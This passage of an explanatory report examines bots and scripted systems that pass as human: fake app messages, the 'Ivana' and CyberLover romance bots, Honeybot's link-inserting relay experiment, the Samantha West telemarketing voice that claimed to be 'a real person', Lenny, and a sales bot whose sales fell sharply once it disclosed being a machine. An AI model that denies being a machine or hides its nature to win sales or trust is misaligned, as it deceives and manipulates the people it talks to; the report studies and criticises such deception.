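NGL began to tag its own messages as coming "from the NGL team" after TechCrunch exposed them. This was clearly better than JDI's mark because the tag was in words, on the message itself, and visible before anyone paid. It was still easy to misread, since a child might not know who "the NGL team" was. After the settlement, NGL said it would label its messages clearly and show them in a different colour. Sendit did not label its fake messages until around late 2024, more than a year after the FTC had told the company that it was under investigation.

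Researchers have measured how a spoken disclosure affects sales calls. Sendit's sales before and after it stopped sending unlabelled messages might have shown the effect of a written one, but the complaint doesn't give those figures. It does include some evidence about small print. Sendit showed the weekly price of its membership in tiny, faint grey type below the large continue button. Many users later complained that they had meant to pay once, to identify one sender, and had not realised they were buying a subscription. The complaint doesn't give a number, and people who want a refund have a reason to say they didn't see the price. Still, the price was on the screen in plain English as they decided to buy, which is more notice than JDI's users got from a two-letter label, often on a page they could not yet open.

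These companies would also have made few sales if users had noticed and understood the labels. Hardly anyone would pay $9.99 to learn who sent a message plainly marked as the app's own, or subscribe to answer HeidiHi after reading that she was a computer program. A company that makes its money this way has good reason to choose a label that people will miss.

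## Ivana and CyberLover: bots that courted strangers

Robert Epstein, an American psychologist, wrote to "Ivana" for nearly four months before he concluded that she was a program. Unlike Sendit's users, who could not question whoever had written to them, he could ask anything he liked. Few people were better prepared to recognize a chatbot. Epstein had directed the Loebner Prize, the annual Turing-test contest, in the early 1990s, and he was editing a 600-page book on the subject by the time he published his story.

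### The letters from Nizhny Novgorod

In *From Russia, with Love* (2007), Epstein writes that he found Ivana through an online dating service. Her photo showed a slim brunette, and her profile placed her in California, near him. Her English was choppy, so he took her for a recent immigrant. When he wrote to her, she replied affectionately and admitted that she lived in Russia. He normally found such distance daunting, but he liked the photos and the warmth of her letters, one of which described a "beautiful flower blossoming in mine soul".

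After two months Epstein was "not suspicious exactly but at least concerned" about the romance. Ivana never phoned, and she was vague about meeting. She wrote over and over about her mother and her friends, and never about films, books or politics. When he mentioned Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown, expecting it to interest a Russian, she ignored it.

In January she told him that she had praised him to a friend during a walk in a park. Epstein looked up the weather in Nizhny Novgorod, her home city, and found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (about −11 °C) and snowing heavily. That proves little, since people in Russian cities do go out in winter, but when he asked her about it, she ignored that question too.

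He then read her letters more carefully and saw that she never answered specific questions. Finally he sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed with love, and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

### Why expertise did not help

Once Epstein suspected he was writing to a program, he needed only one letter to test for it. His expertise may well have helped him think of the test, but it had not made him suspicious any earlier. He thought he was courting a woman rather than judging a contest, and his first doubts were about her commitment to him. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this.

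E-mail also helped to hide the problem. The Drake University user, who was chatting live with Humphrys's program, questioned its repetitions within 15 minutes. Letters that arrive days apart are harder to compare, and because people who write long letters often forget to answer something, an ignored question is less noticeable than it would be in a live chat.

Epstein thinks that the most successful programs of the time fooled people by setting expectations low, as Ivana did by posing as someone who wrote English badly. Her poor English excused her grammar, and it also let him suppose that she had not understood the remark about Putin. The BBC's *Can a computer fool you into thinking it is human?* compares Ivana with Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and became famous in 2014 for supposedly passing the Turing test.

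Mistakes can even make a writer seem more human. Huber, Kowalski and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Social Engineering Using Social Networking Sites* (2009), had ten students exchange Facebook messages with "Julian", whose replies the researchers wrote. Two students said they were sure Julian was human because he made small errors in grammar or spelling. But Ivana also answered a line of gibberish with news of her mother, which bad English could not explain.

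Epstein also says he wasn't thinking clearly because he wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him. This is plausible, and he seems unlikely to have invented such an embarrassing reason, but there is no way to tell how much it mattered compared with the slow letters and the poor English.

Dating site users today are quicker to ask whether they are talking to a machine. *RealityTest* (2026) lists Reddit threads with titles such as "Am I talking to a bot?" and a thread by a user whose match took him for an AI and stopped replying. The researchers searched for such threads by keyword, so the list can't show how common the suspicion is.

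### A program, or a person with form letters?

The letters are Epstein's only evidence that Ivana was software. The keystroke test showed that nobody was reading his messages carefully, but a busy fraudster pasting in the next prewritten letter would also have failed it.

Such fraudsters did exist. Officials at the U.S. Embassy in Moscow wrote in an archived warning, *Internet Dating Scams*, that they heard almost every day from Americans defrauded by internet sweethearts. Krebs on Security (2016) describes a package of love-letter templates that an underground vendor sold to Russian-speaking scammers. The instructions recommended including an e-mail from the woman's mother among the first ten messages and sending at least a dozen e-mails before bringing up travel to meet the man. The package also supplied dozens of excuses for not talking on the phone. Ivana's habits match this closely.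 Alex Holden, the security expert who intercepted the package, said that a skilled fraudster could easily automate the scheme with bots, which suggests that many buyers were still pasting the letters by hand.

The package appeared nine years after Epstein's article, so it doesn't show who wrote to him. The article also mentions no request for money, which is odd for a scam of either kind. However, scammers using this method would have asked late, and Epstein may have stopped writing first. A person sending form letters seems at least as likely as a program. If it was a person, Epstein was wrong to conclude that he had been writing to a machine. Either way, the letters held an expert's interest for months while barely responding to anything he wrote.

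The Christian Science Monitor's *Alan Turing* (2012), citing an interview Epstein gave to the radio programme Radiolab, reports that soon after Ivana he began exchanging e-mails with another chatbot without knowing it. Its programmer recognised his name and told him. This account also comes from Epstein, at second hand, but the programmer's confirmation makes it better evidence of machine deception than the Ivana story. It also suggests that being fooled by Ivana had not taught him to notice the next bot.

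### CyberLover: a seller's boast and a vendor's warning

In December 2007, shortly after Epstein's article, news outlets began to warn of a Russian program called CyberLover. The seller's website offered it to men who wanted to meet women in chat rooms without chatting themselves. According to Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), the seller promised that the program could chat up to ten women at once and persuade them to hand over phone numbers. The seller also boasted that "not a single girl" had yet realised she was talking to a program.

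The seller could hardly have known that, since a woman who realised it would probably just have stopped replying.

PC Tools, an Australian antivirus company, drew attention to the program in a press release, which InformationWeek printed as *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* (2007). The company repeated claims by CyberLover's creators that it could start relationships with up to ten people in 30 minutes and that its victims could not tell it from a human. PC Tools warned that criminals could use it to collect personal details for identity fraud or to lure people to websites that would infect their computers. iTnews' *Online love seekers warned of flirt-bots* adds that the program came with several personalities, from "romantic lover" to "sexual predator".

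Some reports went further, including the Mail & Guardian's *Flirty computer program raises ID theft fears* (2007), which stated, citing PC Tools, that criminals were already using CyberLover. But Mike Greene, a vice president of PC Tools, said in *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* (Fried, 2007) that the company had learned of the program only that week. Asked how widely Russians used it, he said, "We don't have exact statistics, but I think it's early on." Reuters reported that CyberLover would not go on sale until about 15 February 2008. Criminals may have had early copies, but none of these reports names a victim or prints a conversation with the program.

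The numbers also changed as the story spread. Reuters reported ten women at once and the press release ten in half an hour, while Naughton (2007) wrote in *Russian virus could infect the world* that the seller promised between 10 and 20 in half an hour. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General repeated the warning to consumers, citing Reuters. Someone who read all these reports would have thought CyberLover well documented, although nearly everything in them came from one company selling the bot and another selling security software.

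There is some reason to take the warning seriously. The seller itself said that customers could set the program to steer people to a website or get them to top up mobile phone credit, neither of which would be much use to a man looking for a girlfriend. *More on Veronica and Fake Flirting* (Loose Wire Blog, 2007) found that CyberLover's site and a site selling a $450 tool for spamming forums were registered to the same man. A CyberLover employee told Reuters that the program learned only what people were willing to tell it, but this is a poor defence because the program was posing as a human suitor. This makes fraud a believable purpose for the program, but it is not evidence that the program worked.

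### What the bots in Yahoo's chat rooms did

Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues measured other chat-room bots from the same year in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2008). They logged 1,440 hours of public conversation in 21 Yahoo chat rooms in August and November 2007, spent about 100 hours reading the logs, and labelled each user as human, bot or ambiguous. They found 14 types of bot, which had posted about 87,000 messages. They also counted about 343,000 human messages, but these came from August alone, so the bots' share of all messages can't be calculated from the two totals. In some rooms, though, bots were the majority.

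Many of these bots posted on a timer, some about every 40 seconds and others at random intervals. One built its lines from interchangeable parts, which allowed thousands of variations on "Allo Hunks! Enjoy Marjorie! Check My Free Pics". Others reacted to what people wrote. A question mark could prompt "that's a damn good question" or "too much coffee tonight?", followed by a link. The most inventive type repeated remarks that people had made earlier or in other rooms.

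Nearly all of this was advertising. Operators earned money for each click, and one operator with a few hundred bots could reach thousands of users. *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011), a longer version of the study with some later logs, found no clearly harmless bot. Every one posted spam links, kept sending people to its profile, pushed political or religious messages, or tried to spread malicious software.

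The researchers called the bots that repeated human remarks "quite effective in deceiving humans", because people in a busy chat room ignore a comment that makes no sense. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the users what they believed or count clicks. They also identified bots by reading the logs, so they would have labelled a convincing enough bot as a person.

A program detected the labelled bots by measuring how regular each user's timing and message lengths were. It caught every bot sample in the test and wrongly flagged only 17 of 1,713 human samples. The bots that reused human remarks were detectable because they posted on a regular timer. Timing was of little use against the bots that answered questions, because they posted in response to people. But the program needed 100 messages from each user, and someone chatting in a crowded room does not measure the gaps between a stranger's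 messages.

Yahoo's users knew there were bots in its chat rooms, and some had signed petitions asking the company to act. In August 2007, Yahoo began requiring anyone entering a chat room to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The bots were back by early October, possibly because their operators solved the puzzles for them.

### Honeybot: replies from a real person

A borrowed remark can still be out of place. A bot can avoid this by forwarding the message it has just received to another person and passing back that person's reply. Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues, in *Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering* (2010), tested this on three public chat channels, two for dating (English and French) and one for general talk (Italian).

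They tried it because conversation invented by a program had done badly. In the Facebook test by Huber and colleagues, another ten students wrote to "Anna", a chatbot. After three replies they rated it about 80% likely that Anna was a program, and five of the ten were certain. Anna could not say whether the man in her profile picture was her boyfriend, and gave muddled replies to messages containing several questions.

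Honeybot greeted a user with a line such as "hi there" and forwarded the reply to a second user. It then relayed messages between them, changing names where necessary, so that each person seemed to be talking to the bot's account. It could also insert its own messages or replace links the users sent each other.

Every clue that exposed Ivana was a failure to respond to what Epstein had written. Honeybot's users got replies from a real person, who answered when they asked about the weather or mentioned Putin, and who would probably have responded to a line of random keystrokes with "what?" The replies also showed a human's memory, humour and timing. The only false part was the message that the program inserted, and by then the users had good reason to think a human was writing to them.

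The researchers started 5,123 conversations in this way. On the English dating channel, about 70% of the people whom Honeybot greeted replied, half of them within 15 seconds. CyberLover's ten contacts in half an hour therefore seem achievable, although a reply to "hi there" does not establish a relationship. Most conversations were short, with a median of under two minutes when the program did not alter what users wrote about their sex, but a tenth of all conversations lasted more than half an hour.

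The researchers counted clicks on harmless links and compared Honeybot with simpler bots on the same channels.

| How the link reached the user | English dating channel | French dating channel |
|---|---|---|
| Posted publicly every ten minutes | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Sent privately without a greeting | 18.7% | 14.0% |
| Sent as an automatic answer after a greeting, with no second person replying | 37.0% | 37.0% |
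| Sent as an automatic answer in a relayed conversation | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| All links in relayed conversations | 60.1% | 51.7% |

Lauinger and colleagues report a higher figure, 76.1%, in their summary. It covers only the 46 links that Honeybot substituted for a user's own on the English channel, of which people clicked 35. The totals in the last row are more reliable because they are based on 1,456 and 594 links. On the Italian channel, people clicked just 18% of the links. The researchers blamed that channel's chat window, which did not highlight links and required a double click.

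The third and fourth rows are the fairest to compare, because in both cases the program sent a link when the user typed a word it recognised, often the standard "asl?" (age, sex, location). Having a real person on the other side raised the click rate by 17 to 19 percentage points. But more than a third of people still clicked the link from the bot in the third row, which had held no conversation beyond a greeting. That bot probably got more clicks than the cruder spam bots partly because it sent links only to people who had already answered and so were more interested to begin with.

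The French channel regularly warned users not to click on links in private messages, and the researchers saw four such warnings in six hours. Users there still clicked more than half of Honeybot's links. The warnings may have stopped some people, but the channel had no period without them for comparison.

Lauinger and colleagues concluded that the users did not know a bot was involved. They noted that conversations continued well past the three messages after which Huber's students had recognised Anna, and that many users clicked the same link again, apparently because they hadn't found what they expected. The repeated clicks are decent evidence that people took the links seriously. The comparison with Anna is weaker evidence, because Huber's students had been told to judge her. Since each user was talking to a real person, the clicks measure trust in a conversation that a program had tampered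 with, not how many people would mistake a program's own words for a human's.

The experiment raised ethical problems that Huber's group had avoided by recruiting volunteers. Huber's group had wanted to test their bot on unsuspecting people, but they could not get ethical approval through any of the three Swedish universities they asked. Lauinger's institute, EURECOM in France, had no ethics board. Its researchers followed what such boards had recommended in similar cases and got their legal department's approval. They did not ask users for consent, because people who know they are in a study are more cautious. They chose channels where users were largely anonymous, blocked e-mail addresses and deleted the data afterwards.

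The researchers argued that people who chat with strangers already accept the risk of disappointment, a quarrel or falling in love. That is reasonable for an ordinary stranger, but on the English channel Honeybot could also swap words such as "man" and "woman", so that two men could each believe they were talking to a woman. This raised the median length of a conversation from under two minutes to more than five. The users had not agreed to this, and the researchers never told them because they thought the users might be upset. As a result, the researchers never asked users who they thought they had been talking to.

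## Samantha West and Lenny: recorded phrases on the telephone

Unlike Honeybot, in which researchers hid a program behind a real person's words, some telephone sales firms hid an employee behind recordings of somebody else's voice. The employee listened to the customer and pressed keys to play the clips. The most famous of these voices, "Samantha West", made the news in December 2013 because reporters took her for a robot. In the same years, people sick of sales calls began to answer them with recordings of a rambling old man called Lenny. Nobody chose which recordings to play, yet salespeople talked to Lenny for ten minutes or more.

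### The vegetable in tomato soup

Samantha West called Michael Scherer, TIME's Washington bureau chief, on his mobile phone and offered him a deal on health insurance. Her voice was bright and engaging, but something seemed wrong, so Scherer asked her directly whether she was a person or a computer. She gave a charming laugh and said she was real. In *Meet the Robot Telemarketer Who Denies She’s A Robot*, Miller and Nicks (2013) report that when she was then asked which vegetable is in tomato soup, she said she didn't understand the question. She was also asked several times what day of the week yesterday was, and each time she complained of a bad connection.

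A bad connection is a good excuse because nobody can check what the other person hears. But a bad line makes people mishear at random, and Samantha West had trouble only with questions unrelated to insurance.

Several TIME reporters called Samantha West back over the next hour. She gave identical answers each time, and the reporters concluded that she was "definitely a robot". When one of them begged her to say "I'm not a robot", she replied, "I'm a real person", according to TIME's *Robot Telemarketer Employer*. Somebody must have recorded that denial in advance, so the company or its supplier had expected customers to ask.

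Most of the people Samantha West called were not reporters with time to test her, and no source shows how many of them believed she was human. Miller and Nicks quote one person who complained online about a "friendly sounded woman" who "doggedly refused to deviate from her script". That person apparently still thought she was a woman, perhaps because human telemarketers also stick to scripts.

A similar call fooled an analyst at the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, for several minutes in 2012. A chatty female voice asked him four poll questions about what children see on television and online. He said no to the last one, about new content restrictions, but the voice went straight into a pitch for them. This made him suspicious, so he asked whether he was talking to a bot. The voice laughed and said, "No, of course not!" He then asked whether she had been doing this for a long time,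 and heard the same laugh and answer.

He reconstructed the conversation from memory, but he had no obvious reason to make himself look slow to catch on. He thought the format had helped to fool him. People expect a pollster to read from a script and to want only a yes or a no, so a recording needs to do little more than that. Pollsters also tend to sound stiff, and this one was cheerful.

After reading about Samantha West, the newspaper columnist Frank Cerabino tried the same approach on "Jim", who kept calling him about home security. Cerabino's column in the Las Vegas Sun shows how much the system's makers could anticipate. Jim denied being a robot, said he was calling from South Florida, and gave his last name as "Stone. As in a rock." When Cerabino asked for the capital of Uruguay, Jim called it "a great question for a home security expert" and offered to put one on the line. This was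 a better excuse than a bad connection because it fit almost any question and moved the sale along.

### The person pressing the keys

When TIME first rang Premier Health Plans, the company Samantha West was selling for, the man who answered said, "We don't use robot calls, sir," and hung up. John Rasman, a company spokesman, later told TIME that a call-centre worker outside the United States was on the line during every Samantha West call, listening to the customer and choosing which recorded clips to play. The software let English speakers with strong foreign accents screen potential buyers before passing them to American agents.

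Rasman was defending the company, and his best defence was that a person was operating the system. Alexis Madrigal, who wrote about the case for The Atlantic, provides better support for this account. According to Cerabino's summary, Madrigal reasoned that no speech-recognition system of the time could have held such a conversation over a phone line, so a person was probably choosing the phrases. Madrigal then wrote a longer article about the industry, which Gruber (2013) names as *Almost Human*. Consumerist's *That Pre-Recorded Voice Isn’t Really A Robot* explains that an operator of such a system could press "L" to make the voice laugh and other keys to play other phrases. Madrigal suggested calling Samantha West a cyborg, and in this report's terms she was a hybrid bot.

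The reporters' questions could not have revealed that a human operator was playing the clips. The operator may well have known what is in tomato soup, but had no clip about tomatoes to play. The reporters had good evidence that the voice was recorded, and they wrongly concluded that nobody was listening. The ACLU analyst drew the same conclusion from the same kind of evidence and never checked it, though he too may have been talking to an operator who played clips from a keyboard.

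People can also suspect a wholly human caller of being a machine. In the Star Tribune's *Jenn May Have Been a Robot* (2014), a columnist asks "Jenn", who is selling car warranties, to take him off her list. She pauses and repeats her previous line, as a confused employee reading from a script would. He can hear a call centre in the background but wonders whether somebody added the noise to make a robot more convincing. She then agrees to remove his name, and he concludes that he'll "never know" whether she was a robot.

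A customer who took Samantha West for a real person was wrong about her name, her voice and probably her country, but right that a person was on the line. One who called her a robot had noticed the recorded voice but didn't realize a person was there. Because a person was on the line in both cases, neither reaction shows whether people can tell when nobody is there.

### Why firms used soundboards

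The industry calls this technique soundboard calling, or sometimes avatar calling. The operator can usually break in with their own voice. Accents were a large part of the appeal. Jacob Munns, who ran the soundboard company Perfect Pitch, told KSL that clients had complained that customers could not understand foreign agents. *More lessons in human-computer team-ups* quotes Madrigal, who called Americans' xenophobia the product's main selling point.

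In the same passages, Michael Bills, whose company CallAssistant used the system, says that annual staff turnover in outbound sales fell from 400% to between 135% and 140% with it. He says employees took pride in successful calls and could tell themselves "that wasn't me" after failed ones. These are a seller's own figures, though rejection plausibly hurts less when the customer is shouting at a recording.

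Consumerist gives an argument that soundboards protect customers because a recording always includes legally required disclosures, which a tired or dishonest agent may skip. That is a fair point about disclosures, but soundboards don't help a customer whose question has no matching clip.

### Why FTC staff changed their minds

In 2008 the FTC barred telemarketers from calling customers with a recorded message unless they had agreed in writing. Bills's company asked whether the rule covered soundboards. In September 2009 FTC staff replied that it did not, because a live agent "controls the content and continuity of what is said". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out this history in its opinion in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017). The staff had assumed that one agent would stay with one customer for the whole call, listen to every word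 and step in when the clips ran out.

Over the following years, customers complained that the clips did not answer their questions and that no live person came on the line even when they asked for one. The staff also found evidence that agents were handling several calls at once, which nobody can do with their own voice. In November 2016 the staff therefore withdrew the 2009 letter and announced that they would treat soundboard calls as robocalls.

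They considered limiting each agent to one call at a time but rejected the idea because having a person rather than a computer start the message "makes little difference from the call recipient's perspective" (quoted in Saunders and Carter, 2019, *Comments in Opposition to the Petition for Declaratory Ruling*).

A lawsuit against the soundboard company Yodel shows what the staff meant. Yodel's computer dialled the numbers, and agents in India pressed buttons in the order set by a script. The first clip was "Hello this is Amy, I am security advisor, can you hear me okay?" Almost anyone will say yes, and the question sets up the excuse of a bad line.

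In a call that the court quoted, a man named Braver asked what company Amy was with. In response, he heard a recorded question about whether he was a US citizen. He said yes and repeated his question, then heard another about whether his home had at least two bedrooms. Later he explained at some length that he didn't understand what was causing false alarms in his neighbourhood. The reply was "That's fine", followed by one last question about his security system. The court chose these excerpts to make a point, so they may be worse than the average call. Still, a person was supposedly listening to Braver, yet the replies were about as relevant as clips played on a timer.

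Yodel made 77,912,856 calls in this campaign, which produced fewer than 17,000 leads and at most 150 new customers, or about one customer for every half a million calls. Many people presumably never picked up, or hung up on the sales pitch as they would have on anyone's, so these results don't show that people saw through Amy.

The industry lost its legal challenges. A district court upheld the 2016 letter in April 2017. A year later an appeals court threw the case out because a staff letter is not a final agency decision, and the FTC (2018) told marketers that its staff's view had not changed. A separate law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, requires consent before a sales call to a home can use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In 2019 a federal court in Oklahoma held Yodel liable under it. Yodel and its client then asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies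 that law, for an exemption, and the FCC (2020) refused. The court's order in *Braver v. Northstar Alarm Services, LLC* (2021) forbade Yodel to make soundboard marketing calls without written consent. The FCC (2024) confirmed that the consent requirement also covers AI-generated voices.

All these decisions were about whether a firm needed permission to call, and the recorded claim to be a real person did not decide any of them. When TIME asked Chris Haerich, of a telemarketers' trade association, in 2013 whether any regulation stopped a robot from lying about being a robot, she said, "That's one I've never been asked before."

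### Lenny

Lenny is a set of 16 recordings that a server plays to unwanted callers, always in the same order. Their origins are uncertain, but the usual story is that someone made them for a company that wanted to answer telemarketers politely, and that they were later adapted for home use. The speaker, who was not a professional actor, put on an old man's voice.

*Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) describes how Lenny's server works. The server plays "Hello, this is Lenny" and waits. If the caller doesn't respond within seven seconds, it plays "Hello?" Once the caller has spoken and then been silent for 1.55 seconds, it plays the next recording. After the sixteenth recording, it goes back to the fifth and repeats the last twelve for as long as the caller stays. Unlike ELIZA, which used the words people typed, the server has no speech recognition and detects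 only whether the caller is making a sound.

About 500 people were using this server. Some forwarded known nuisance numbers to it automatically. Others answered the phone, asked the caller to hold, and transferred the call. Those callers had just spoken to a person, which probably made Lenny more believable.

### A call about interest rates

Sahin and colleagues transcribed a call from "Adam", who claimed to work for the head office of Visa and Mastercard. He began by saying he believed Lenny had pressed one for a lower interest rate, "right?" Lenny replied with his second recording, in which he says he can barely hear. Adam repeated the question, and Lenny answered with the third recording, "yes yes yes".

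Adam then said that Lenny was paying 19.9% interest. In the fourth recording, Lenny says "oh good, yes, yes, yes", a strange response to an expensive debt. But Adam wanted a yes and went on to promise a rate below 10%. In the fifth, Lenny says that someone called last week about the same thing and asks whether it was Adam. Adam asked whether those people had given Lenny the low rate. In the sixth, Lenny asks for the caller's name. Adam gave it and repeated his question.

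In under a minute, Adam heard five recordings that played regardless of what he said, and he treated each as a response. Sahin and colleagues explain this with conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies how people take turns in talk. After asking a question, people expect an answer and hear whatever comes next as one. Telemarketers' scripts rely on questions that invite a yes, because a yes gives the caller the next turn. Two of Lenny's first four recordings are yeses, and the one before them gets the caller to repeat what he just asked.

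The wording is also vague enough to fit different offers. "The same thing" can mean a loan, a roof or a donation to the police. In the next recording, Lenny says that his third eldest, Larissa, was talking about "this" only last week. He says she was the first in the family to go to university and thinks he should look into this sort of thing. The story takes up time and sounds like interest in the offer, whatever it is. Sendit's fake questions worked in the same way.

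Lenny's next three recordings all ask the caller to repeat something, so Adam had to ask four times whether Lenny kept up with his card payments before he got another "yes, yes, yes". Lenny then says that the last time somebody rang, he "went for something that I shouldn't have", and his eldest, Rachel, wouldn't speak to him for a week. This might make an honest caller stop, but Adam asked for the card number again. Lenny must have sounded to him like a man who had fallen for a telephone offer before.

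Later Lenny called out "hello? are you there?", and Adam assured him, "yes sir, i'm here." Adam was having to prove to a recording that he was on the line. Over about two minutes, he asked Lenny six times to fetch his card. In the sixteenth recording, Lenny asked him to hang on, and ducks started quacking. Adam asked whether Lenny was getting the card "or should i hang up?" The call ended after five and a half minutes, and Adam never suggested that Lenny was a machine.

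The fixed order did not suit every caller. One salesperson who needed to know whether Lenny already had a security system would not accept his happy "yes" and kept repeating the question. Sahin and colleagues say such breakdowns in the opening were very rare in their recordings.

### How many callers noticed

The owner of the server had posted 487 recorded calls on YouTube by November 2016. Sahin and colleagues studied 200 of them, chosen at random but with a spread of lengths similar to the full set, plus a few outliers such as an hour-long call. Most were sales calls, 59 were scams and 14 were appeals for money. Callers stayed on the line for 10 minutes and 13 seconds on average and heard about 27 recordings, so a typical caller heard much of the script twice. Only 11 of the 200 callers (5.5%) said they were talking to a recording or an automated system.

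This is one of the few counts of how often people detected a scripted bot, but it probably overstates how well Lenny deceived callers. The owner chose which calls to publish and had reason to prefer long, funny ones. The server logged 19,402 calls over 18 months, and 78% of them lasted less than two minutes. Many of these short calls were forwarding faults or calls dropped by an automatic dialler, but the researchers could not listen to all of them, so some callers may have recognised a recording at once and hung up. The 4,094 longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes, not ten.

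The count also includes only people who said aloud that they had realised Lenny was a machine. Among the scam callers, 89% hung up without a proper goodbye. Most had probably just lost patience with a man who would not fetch his card, but the recordings can't show what they thought. The safest conclusion is that many callers spent several minutes with Lenny without voicing any suspicion that he was a machine, and that more than 5.5% noticed.

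Seven of the other callers thought that Lenny had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked whether he was playing a prank. They had noticed that something was wrong and looked for a human explanation, as the Drake University user did. Exact repetition had convinced TIME's reporters that Samantha West was a recording, but some old men do tell the same story twice. Lenny's age could also explain his poor hearing, his long pauses and his habit of talking about his daughters while someone was trying to sell him a driveway. It could even explain why he answered a different question from the one he was asked, whereas a bad connection could explain only why he didn't hear it.

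Epstein blamed his own mistake partly on wanting to be loved. Lenny's callers weren't looking for love, and they were professionals who spoke to strangers all day, so neither loneliness nor inexperience can be necessary for this kind of error. But they did want a donation, an appointment or a card number from him. They also followed a script, so they were listening for whether he owned the house or paid the electricity bill. Checking whether he was a real person wasn't part of the script, and in those years few callers would have had reason to do it.

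Some callers had little to lose by staying on the line. One man offering home repairs tried to book a visit for three o'clock and talked to Lenny for more than six minutes before the recordings began to repeat. When Lenny asked for the second time whether he had called last week, the man patiently said no again. About two minutes later he started to laugh. He first thought Lenny was a person with a "routine", then decided it might be a recording and correctly predicted that it would ask him to repeat himself. He stayed on for about two more minutes anyway, explaining that he was paid by the hour.

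## An automated sales caller that did not say it was a machine

A person chose the clips on every Samantha West call, so her calls could not show how well a machine sells without help. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, compared human and machine callers directly. In their field experiment, a financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers, each randomly assigned to a human sales worker or a chatbot. Because the assignment was random, a large difference in sales between the groups is good evidence that the type of caller caused it.

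The offer was easy to accept. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an attractive loan renewal, which borrowers accepted or refused within a minute.

### Sales with and without a disclosure

The experiment had six groups. Proficient workers called one group, inexperienced workers called another, and the bot called the other four. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, one of the bot's groups was never told that the caller was a machine. Of the other three, one was told at the start of the conversation, one after the conversation, and one only after buying something.

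When the bot did not say it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

That percentage is relative, so the number of lost buyers depends on how often the bot made a sale when it didn't say it was a machine. If it sold to 200 of every 1,000 people it called, disclosure at the start of the call would have cut that to about 41. If it sold to 50 of every 1,000, disclosure would have cut that to about 10. In both cases, the bot loses four out of five buyers and goes from matching the best workers to doing slightly worse than the inexperienced ones.

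Customers who knew they were talking to a bot also had much shorter calls, and some ended them early. Sales were still lower after Luo and colleagues accounted for customers who hung up at the disclosure, before hearing the offer, and for those who never responded.

### How many customers thought it was a person?

The experiment measured purchases but not how many customers thought the bot was a person, so it has no detection rate to compare with the 5.5% of Lenny's callers who said they were talking to a recording.

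Still, the sales figures make it unlikely that many customers had recognised the bot by the time they heard the offer. Suppose half of them had, and bought as rarely as the customers who were told at the start. For the bot to match the proficient workers overall, the other half would have had to buy about 1.8 times as often as those workers' customers. A bot following a structured script probably wouldn't outsell a good salesperson by that much.

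This reasoning is weaker for customers who realized later in the call that they were talking to a machine. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced purchases less when it came late, so someone who became suspicious halfway through might still have bought. An announcement also makes the customer think about the machine before anything else, whereas a customer with a vague private doubt may be thinking mainly about the loan.

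### Why a sales script suits a bot

The calls were highly structured, which gave the bot few chances to fail. In such calls, the company decides what to offer, the caller asks most of the questions, and nearly all of the customer's likely replies are versions of yes, no, how much, or not now. A bot can also deliver the offer the same way on every call, which an inexperienced worker may not manage.

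Choi and colleagues describe in more detail a caller of this kind, which a Chinese online lender introduced in 2018 to chase overdue payments. The program confirms the borrower's name, states the debt and usually asks for payment within two hours. It then sorts the reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already, and responds accordingly. If a borrower is too busy to pay, the program may express understanding and ask for just a few minutes. Yelling or complaining about the calls fits none of the categories, so the program moves to its closing words. The program is far more capable than ELIZA's keyword rules, but it still depends on people saying something its designers expected.

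The debt caller did clearly worse than human collectors. On the first answered call, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the program than with a person, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Conversations with the program were 31 seconds shorter on average, though borrowers were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds. Human collectors took over on the sixth day and made up most of the difference. But a year later, borrowers who had first heard from the program had still repaid 1% less of the original overdue amount than those who had heard only from people.

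At least two things could explain why the debt caller did badly and the loan seller did well. The debt caller's synthetic voice was easy to recognise, so borrowers hardly needed a disclosure. It also asked people to give up money, which is harder than offering them a loan. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, and borrowers did break such promises more often. Because the two bots differed in both voice and task, the study can't show how much a more human voice would have helped.

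How well a sales bot does compared with human agents seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Siliang Tong, one of Luo's co-authors, compared the two in the dissertation *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications in Automating Customer Services and Employee Supervision* (2020) and found that voice bots could do worse than people when the persuasion was more complex. The undisclosed bot's success at selling loans is therefore evidence about short, predictable calls, and much weaker evidence about whether the same bot could have handled a customer who argued.

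### Were customers wrong to mind?

Luo and colleagues found that when the bot disclosed that it was a machine, customers were curt with it and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Since the undisclosed bot had sold as well as proficient workers, they attributed this reaction to customers' subjective perception of machines rather than to a lack of competence. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo connects this wariness with films like the Terminator series.

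The sales figures show that the bot presented the offer competently. But someone deciding on a loan may also want a caller who can answer an unexpected question or be held to what they said. A bot built for a structured call is less likely to offer either, so some of the customers' reluctance may have been sensible. Customers may also dislike what the bot implies about the company. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Castelo and colleagues in which people rated a service lower after learning that it used a chatbot, because they attributed the choice to cost-cutting.

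Luo argues in the INFORMS release that bots can benefit customers, since a company that saves on labour can charge less. That is possible, but a company could explain the saving to customers and let them decide. Most of the people who bought from the undisclosed bot would apparently have refused if it had said at the start that it was a machine, so the information mattered to their decision, whether or not their reasons were good.

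### Truck drivers and a bot that hesitates

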